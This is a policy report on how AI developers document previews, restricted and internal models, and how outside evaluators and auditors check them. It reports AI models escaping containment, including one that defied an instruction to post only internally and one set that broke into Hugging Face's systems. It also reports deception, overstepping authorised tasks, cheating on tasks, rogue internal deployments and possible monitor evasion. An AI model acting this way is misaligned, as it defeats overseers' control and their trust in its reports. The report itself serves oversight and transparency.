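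The content of the cards has also improved, at least by the company's account. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it was giving more information than in earlier cards, including about training data, distribution and intended uses. The card was for a preview, so Google evidently no longer believed that such detail had to wait until general availability.

The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was ready 65 days before general availability, the reverse of the order in 2025. The date on the card suggests that Google did not revise it when the stable version came out on 7 May, so a customer reading it after that date would be relying on a description written for the preview. That would do no harm if the two versions were identical, but Google would have helped readers by saying so in the card.

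Google timed the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, its largest model of autumn 2026, to the model's general release. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google announced the model on 30 September and began with a restricted release to trusted cybersecurity defenders. Google opened it to everyone on 13 October, the date on both the model card and a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has sections on independent external testing, including one on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, an area where the company had reported only its own results in May 2025.

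Practice elsewhere is harder to summarise, partly because "preview" sometimes describes a cloud company's service rather than the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list xAI's Grok 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as previews in August 2026, but the label applies to Google's hosting of these models. A developer may consider its model finished while a cloud company still offers it as a preview, so a cloud platform's label doesn't reliably show what the developer should have published.

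### When the label marks a real difference

A preview label matters most when it limits who can use the model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google restricted its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October 2026 while it gathered feedback and worked on its safeguards. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later. Until then, most people could not benefit from the model or misuse it.

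Nothing comparable changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it became generally available on 17 June 2025. The public had been using it since March. Doshi (2025) wrote in the announcement, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, that companies such as Snap had already been running the latest versions in production for weeks. Any risks the model posed to users or third parties mostly began well before the label changed.

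Google released three versions in 84 days, so early test results could have gone out of date here too, but the changes were modest. Between the March and May versions, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 86.7% to 83.0%, and the score on one coding benchmark rose from 70.4% to 75.6%. Google published the results for both versions side by side three days after it released the May version. For the frontier tests, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity evaluations and otherwise relied on the March results. Continuing changes to a model are therefore a reason to date the results and name the version, but not a reason to withhold the results.

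Delay is easier to justify for a long technical report, which takes more work to write and revise. Even then, the justification ended before general availability. When Google released the June version, it announced that this would become the stable version within a couple of weeks, and Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) confirmed in *Gemini 2.5* on 17 June that it had made no changes. Customers were therefore using the final model under a preview label for the last 12 days before general availability. The equivalent period for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was 28 days. Google may have needed that time to finish the report, which would be ordinary and forgivable, but then the delay was due to the writing rather than the state of the model.

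Support terms also differ, but they matter mainly to businesses. In the Google developer forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a user complained that Google had announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, giving 11 days' notice instead of the promised two weeks. Support terms have no bearing on whether the public should know that a model has crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks.

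Under strict requirements for previews, developers might keep models to themselves for longer, and outside researchers would lose the chance to find problems early. That worry is reasonable for a full technical report but less persuasive for a model card, because Google has kept up a fast pace of previews while publishing cards for its main ones on the first day. In March and the first half of April 2026, it launched at least seven previews through its programming interface. Early access is also a poor substitute for the developer's own results. Outsiders could test Gemini 2.5 Pro as much as they liked in April 2025, but they could not have learned from those tests that Google's internal alarm had gone off.

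A rule that required documentation only at general availability would also exempt models that never reach it. Gemini 3 Pro was in public preview for 111 days before Google shut it down and redirected requests to another preview. Customers could not always avoid previews by waiting for stable models. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, another thread on Google's forum, a business preparing for the retirement of Gemini 2.5 in June 2026 noted that the newer models it could find were still previews. Google had published cards for those previews, but if it had treated them as it treated Gemini 2.0 Pro, the business would have had to choose a replacement without a card.

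## What do developers publish about models that only staff or selected customers can use?

Outsiders can't test a restricted or internal model, as they can a public preview that lacks a model card, so they depend on what its developer publishes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published long system cards for models that only a few organisations could use. They disclosed much less about models that only their own staff could use, and some of those disclosures followed accidents.

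### Restricted releases

The table covers Anthropic's Mythos models up to September 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The access dates are for selected customers, but outside safety testers had access to some of the models earlier.

| Model | Selected users | Access began | System card | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 11 named launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Specific sources of training data, data workers' pay, energy use |
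| Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of trusted partners | June 2026 | June 2026, shared with Fable 5 | Number of parameters, architecture, training data |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | About 20 organisations | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | Partners' names, specific sources of training data |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Selected partners | Early September 2026 | By 10 September 2026, shared with Fable 5.1 | Parts of the linked risk report, which Anthropic redacted |

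Anthropic decided against a general launch of Mythos Preview, which makes it the best test of whether a developer can document a model without one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page for its cybersecurity partners, lists the launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not the other organisations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported tests of its hacking skills, alignment, general ability and potential to help with biological and chemical weapons. It also included results on political bias and users' wellbeing, although Anthropic considered these less relevant to a few cybersecurity partners. The company admitted that it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate its models' abilities.

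The card gives much less detail about how Anthropic made the model. The company described its training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. It wrote that it hires data workers through platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it gave no pay rates. The contents list has no section on computing power or energy. The transparency index classes these subjects as upstream, the category in which Titan Text scored zero in 2023. A restricted model can evidently have an excellent safety document and still do poorly in that category, which makes up a third of the index.

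The card could also be considered late, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, 42 days before the public could read about it. Anthropic also published its first Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the danger from its models, in February, but the most capable model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6. The omission may have been innocent, since the report and the start of internal use were so close together, but it left the public with an outdated picture of Anthropic's models for six weeks.

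The later Mythos models are weaker evidence because Anthropic covered Mythos 5 in the same card as Fable 5, the version for general use, and would presumably have written a card for Fable 5 anyway. It also published a shared card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November. A shared card still helps ordinary customers see what the model underneath their product can do. For example, Anthropic reported in the 5.1 card that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests.

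OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because two White House offices asked it to limit the release on security grounds, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June and released the models broadly 13 days later, on 9 July.

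It was slightly unclear whether the government had approved the preview's participants. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it had. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) stated only that the company had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI did not name the participants, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

The card was available on the first day of the preview. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in coding tasks, though the rate remained low. It rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical" in its safety policy. It promised an updated card for general availability. OpenAI intended to launch broadly within weeks, so it had probably written most of the card with ordinary customers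 in mind.

Before GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, OpenAI also estimated how it would behave with the public. Staff took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply, and used automatic labels to count replies that broke the company's rules. They forecast, for instance, that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. To check the method, they also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with its behaviour in actual use. The median error was a factor of 1.2. A company without an existing chatbot couldn't copy this method, but OpenAI's use of it weakens the argument that no information about a model's behaviour in use can exist before customers use it.

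### Why internal use matters to outsiders

A developer's staff may rely on a model long before anyone else can examine it. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and supervised it less closely, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic considered how an AI with such access might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. If that happened, customers of a later model could be relying on safety results that an earlier, unreleased model had corrupted.

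Developers also use internal models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on a workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that companies often use new models to advance AI research before releasing them. In the same week in September, two leading developers disclosed that AI was doing more of the work of building its next version (Barrett, 2026, *AI is now building its own successor*). If this work speeds up progress enough, the best public model will be a poor guide to how capable companies' internal models are.

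Accidents with internal models can also affect other people's systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced around May that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During a test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier around it, then submitted its work to a public coding contest on GitHub.

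OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries cited it. When an outside team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, Opus found the submission, used its ideas and credited it. So a model that no outsider could use had influenced the work of a competitor's model within weeks. As far as OpenAI reported, this caused no harm, and the contestants benefited.

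In its 20 July post, OpenAI was unusually frank about how the model misbehaved. It explained that its existing tests had missed the problem, and that it had paused staff access, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. But it didn't name the model, say how many incidents occurred or give the dates of the pause. It wrote that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions in a small set of replayed cases, but gave no figures.

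In a more serious accident in July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main one was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI began handling the accident as a security incident on 5 July and published a detailed report on 26 August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings.

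OpenAI's post of 20 July did not mention this break-in, though staff had been dealing with it for two weeks. The company may have wanted to finish investigating first, which is a normal reason to wait. But the post would have badly misled anyone who took it as a full account of OpenAI's recent trouble with internal models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

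### Reviews and publication at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company now handles models before release. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards. The details below are from 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main checks | Regular publication |
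|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems, with training cut off from the internet | Containment and monitoring | None specified |
| Internal deployment | In staff members' real work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, before staff use | None specified |
| External deployment | In customers' hands | Further safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing | System card |

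OpenAI calls the move from research to staff use a major change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. Before that move, staff test the model for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves. These tests produce the kind of results a system card contains, but OpenAI publishes its regular public document only at the last stage, when the model goes to customers.

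Between those points, the public depends on OpenAI's policy for disclosing incidents. The company investigates failures of its safeguards even if they caused no harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides. This is better than leaving the choice to the team involved, but outsiders have no say and can't see the incidents OpenAI keeps private.

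The policy has produced some useful disclosures. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, that a person began checking three minutes later, and that staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. These figures show that OpenAI detected the problem quickly but was slow to stop it. OpenAI could have supplied similar figures in July.

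The public knows much less about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

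These statements explain why OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back, but readers would need the test results to judge how badly it failed, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra had fixed the problem when it came out in November. Cancelling a launch removes the usual occasion for publishing a system card, although failed tests are at least as informative as passed ones. A developer could also keep using a model internally after finding it unfit for customers, and a disclosure rule tied to release dates would never require it to report this.

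### Proposals for reporting on internal use

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the US government a closer look at AI's part in that work. This would fill a gap, since a system card describes a model and may include little about the work it does inside the company. But outside researchers would gain little from reports that officials kept confidential.

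In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories went further, calling for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. A disclosure rule relies on a company to describe its own conduct, so an audit could reveal problems that the company had missed or preferred not to report.

Other proposals focus on automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of improving AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) made 23 recommendations on the subject in August. It wants countries with national AI institutes to develop joint guidelines and the technical means to verify what developers do. It also cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination. Governments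 would struggle to pace this research without knowing how much of it models were doing.

OpenAI has accepted part of the argument for early documentation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) In some cases, this documentation would exist months before launch. But OpenAI was writing about having the documentation, and a company can have a thorough safety case without showing it to anyone outside.

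A useful public report on internal use could be fairly short, unlike Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. A developer could state roughly how much of the work its newest model does in each job that Charnock and colleagues list, such as writing code and testing other models. Given OpenAI's accidents, it could also say when staff gained access, which outside systems the model could reach, and what went wrong.

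### Are there good reasons for silence?

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. A full account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape, and a public list of the organisations with access to a powerful hacking model would be useful to people trying to steal it. Even announcing that such a model exists may attract attempts at theft.

Both companies nonetheless disclosed how dangerous they thought their models were. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. OpenAI warned in August that its coming model GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it did. Security concerns therefore seem to justify redacting a document more often than withholding it entirely.

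Redaction makes a report harder to trust, because a company could cut embarrassing material and call it dangerous. For its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to an internal team and to technical staff more broadly. It also planned to show them to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Outside review is a sensible safeguard if the reviewers are independent and can publish their objections.

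Trade secrets can keep a developer from publishing the evidence for its claims. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's unusually large gains came from human research and not from AI speeding up the company's work. It considered its interviews with the people involved the most direct evidence for this, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were commercially sensitive research (quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*). The public therefore has to take the company's word on an important claim. The obvious remedy is confidential outside review, and in November OpenAI began a trial of "embedded" assessments by four outside groups (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

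Secrecy about training data is different because it continues after launch. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI begins its brief description of the data with "Like OpenAI's other models". The model's early stage therefore doesn't explain why the company says so little, though it may have commercial reasons.

Constant change is the reason closest to Amazon's 2023 complaint, and it is somewhat persuasive for internal models. Staff may use several checkpoints of the same model, so writing a full system card for each would waste effort. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that the system cards in its collection averaged about 30,700 words and were hard to compare, since companies run different tests or run the same test under different conditions. Publishing more such cards would not necessarily leave the public better informed.

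For models with outside users, developers have found workable ways to account for changes between versions. Anthropic specified that its Mythos Preview results came from the final checkpoint unless it stated otherwise. Some biological tests took too long to run on that checkpoint, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier one and used automated tests to confirm that the two had similar abilities. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 6 August but kept the older version in its coding product. The new card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the versions "July" and "August" to distinguish them. For internal models, a periodic report like Anthropic's Risk Reports would suit the pace of change better than a card for every checkpoint, provided that the company updated it when staff began using something much more capable.

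These cases are strong evidence that developers don't have to wait for general availability to disclose information about a model. Anthropic documented a model that it had decided not to make generally available, and OpenAI published test results 13 days before general release. Both are rich companies with large safety teams, so a start-up might reasonably need more time. General availability is still a sensible deadline for final figures and information about ordinary customers, and OpenAI treated it that way when it promised an updated card.

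Anthropic and OpenAI also had reasons to write at length. Anthropic needed to explain why it was withholding its best model, and doing so also advertised the model's abilities. OpenAI wanted to reassure a nervous government. A developer without such motives might publish nothing about a restricted model, and if it never announced the model, outsiders would not know that a document was missing.

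## How can outsiders check a model that they cannot freely use?

Outsiders who can't freely use a model need its developer to give them access before they can test the claims in its system card. Some evaluators can query the model, a few see company records, and very few examine the weights. The developer usually decides who gets this access and has some control over what they may publish.

### What each kind of access can confirm

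| Access | A system card claim it can confirm | One it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | The risk rating follows from the reported results and the developer's own policy | The reported results are accurate |
| Queries to the model | The model gets roughly the stated score on a public benchmark | The model lacks a dangerous ability that safeguards might be hiding |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The underlying model can find unknown flaws in software | The model caused no incidents while staff were using it |
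| Internal records and staff interviews | The developer ran the tests it describes and followed its release procedure | The records are complete, with no hidden models or training runs |
| Weights | The model has the stated size and architecture | The people who prepared its training data received fair pay |

A reader of the GPT-5.6 card can compare OpenAI's "High" rating for cybersecurity with the definition in the company's safety policy. But they can't check OpenAI's forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, because the forecast came from private ChatGPT conversations. Querying the model would help only a little, because at that rate an evaluator would need about 116,000 realistic conversations to expect ten such replies.

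Querying a model can more easily refute a claim of safety than confirm one. A single harmful answer shows that the model can produce harmful output, but a refusal may only mean that a filter blocked it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without guardrails, to learn how much harm a model could do if the guardrails failed.

OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final checkpoint and a version OpenAI called "railfree", and could read the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

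METR's main measurement contributed little to that judgement. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So even an evaluator with privileged access trusted the company for some of its evidence.

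METR also pointed out that a future model might look well behaved because it had learned to evade monitoring. It wrote that evaluators can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Outsiders can also check a model through company records. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That disagreement would have been much less convincing from someone who had read only the public version.

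Access to records is not a substitute for access to a model. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, so they could assess the company's reasoning but not run their own tests.

An evaluator with the weights can study a model's internal activity or train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Anyone can do this with a downloadable model, but developers of closed models seldom allow it, partly because they fear theft. That fear is reasonable, since attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that thieves had taken one of its access keys for public models in March and that attackers had probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

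Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of computer hardware, might let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it. They might also keep the developer from seeing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this kind of testing, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

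The developer and the evaluator first agree on a contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as mostly bespoke and confidential, though they note that OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's reasons for signing them, including validating its safety claims and guarding against blind spots. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

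The developer then provides access to one or more checkpoints, normally through an API, and sometimes adds documents. For example, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its coding tool and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is unusual, as most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model, according to figures collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in 2025. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model. That November it had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In April 2026 another evaluator, SecureBio, had eight days to assess two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. An evaluator with eight days has little time to follow up an odd result. If it finds a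 serious problem six days before launch, the developer will struggle to fix it without delaying the release. These figures don't prove that access is shrinking, because the two groups run different tests.

Once the evaluator has drafted a report, the developer reviews it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI seems to have behaved well in this case, but the public is less likely to hear about cases where a developer blocks a report.

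METR published its post on 26 June 2026, the day the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 opened, so the public could read an outside assessment 13 days before they could use the model.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both then called AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested two models before release in late 2024. They published their own reports four weeks after the release of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after the release of OpenAI's o1. Brundage and colleagues write that government institutes have sometimes had deeper access than most private evaluators, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents. They also found that developers' system cards often omit the details of outside tests and sometimes don't name the tester.

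### Evaluators inside the company

Tests run shortly before launch can miss problems that arise earlier in development, even if testers get more days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

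METR had already tried an approach not tied to launches. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

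None of the four companies could veto the published report, but each could redact what it had shared and could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the omissions made the report somewhat more favorable to the companies than one a fully independent body might have written.

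In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" and promises that METR will publish its results. The aim is for outsiders to examine safety evidence that Anthropic can't publish, then report their conclusions.

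METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the first results, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions, and METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to interpretation, so an outside expert might have read it differently.

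OpenAI's trial of embedded assessments, which began in November, gives outsiders narrower access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

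Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the trial but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. One of the four groups, Goodfire, seemed to him to be doing contract work for OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| Evaluation | Access | Length or date | Developer's control over publication |
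|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, written reasoning, questionnaire answers | Published 26 June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR, four companies | Internal models and non-public information | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | No veto, but companies could redact or silently withdraw |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic | Internal Risk Report only | Published 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
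| METR, Anthropic's research | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | October 2026 | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could disclose that |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Four months, announced November 2026 | OpenAI may redact confidential information and decline to attest to staff statements |

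Better access won't help if the developer's claims are too vague to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She considers talk of "auditing" and "verifying" premature.

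Apollo has tried to supply such claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific statements by the developer and report publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to defeat the methods used to align or control it or its successors:

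- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use looks the easiest to refute, because that would take only one clear counterexample in the logs. Any of the four claims would be much harder to confirm, since a lack of contrary evidence might only mean that the evaluators didn't look hard enough.

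### Was the tested model the one released?

An evaluation result holds only for the checkpoint tested, and developers sometimes release a different one under the same name.

The model that outsiders test before release can differ from the one customers get, as happened with OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, reported a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize tested o3 again after its release in April 2025, and it scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one tested in December and had been tuned for chat and other products, so anyone who chose o3 because of its December score was relying on a result for a model they couldn't buy. The released version also used less computing power, so the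 scores don't show how much of the drop came from the change of model.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena's operators thought that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

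Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem, because the name stayed the same while the model behind it changed. Developers reached the March 2025 preview through an API address ending in "03-25". On 6 May, Google redirected that address to the new May version. Google announced the change, and it was convenient for many customers. But the address still ended in "03-25", and a researcher who used it a week later to repeat a March test would have been testing a different model, one that did worse on competition mathematics and better on a coding benchmark.

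Changes to the software around a model can also make a result outdated, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". For example, a favourable safety test may no longer apply after a developer relaxes a filter, even if the weights are identical.

Developers could solve part of the problem by permanently assigning each version name to one version and keeping old versions available long enough for others to repeat tests. This costs money, and a developer may have good reason to withdraw a version with a dangerous flaw. If it does, requests for the old version should return an error, so that nobody mistakes the new model for the old one.

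Developers could also publish a statement of differences in each system card. It would name the checkpoint each evaluator tested, describe later changes, and list the tests the developer had repeated. Anthropic did some of this for Mythos Preview when it disclosed that certain biological results came from an earlier checkpoint. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and it would have done more than any of the other remedies to prevent confusion about o3 and Llama 4.

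Retesting is more expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting its frequency by how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and use automated monitoring to catch changes in an API's behaviour. They also propose "live certification", in which auditors state the model version and safety settings that a finding covers, and the finding lapses if these change materially. There is not yet an agreed threshold for a material change. If a preview changes every few weeks, a low threshold might cause almost every finding to lapse, but a high one would miss important changes.

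All of these remedies depend on the developer to identify its versions honestly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors build statistical signatures of the models they test and check these against the deployed models. They could then detect a substitution without relying on the model's name.

### Proposals for full audits

A developer might let auditors examine its best-behaved product while using a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness" and say that an audit could miss, for example, internal research models and preview builds for partners. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its unreleased models. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

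| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy safety practices, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
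| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, power to examine any decision | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

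Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year. The arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI made later in 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal records and contact with staff. But Apollo needed OpenAI's attestation, which is closer to AAL-1, where auditors rely heavily on the company's formal statements. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will also cover only one training run, though that run is the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

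#### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor's payment should not depend on its findings, but Brundage and colleagues don't think this rule is enough, because the auditor may still hope for repeat business or continued access. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Among other safeguards, they propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and at AAL-3 they would require someone else to pay.

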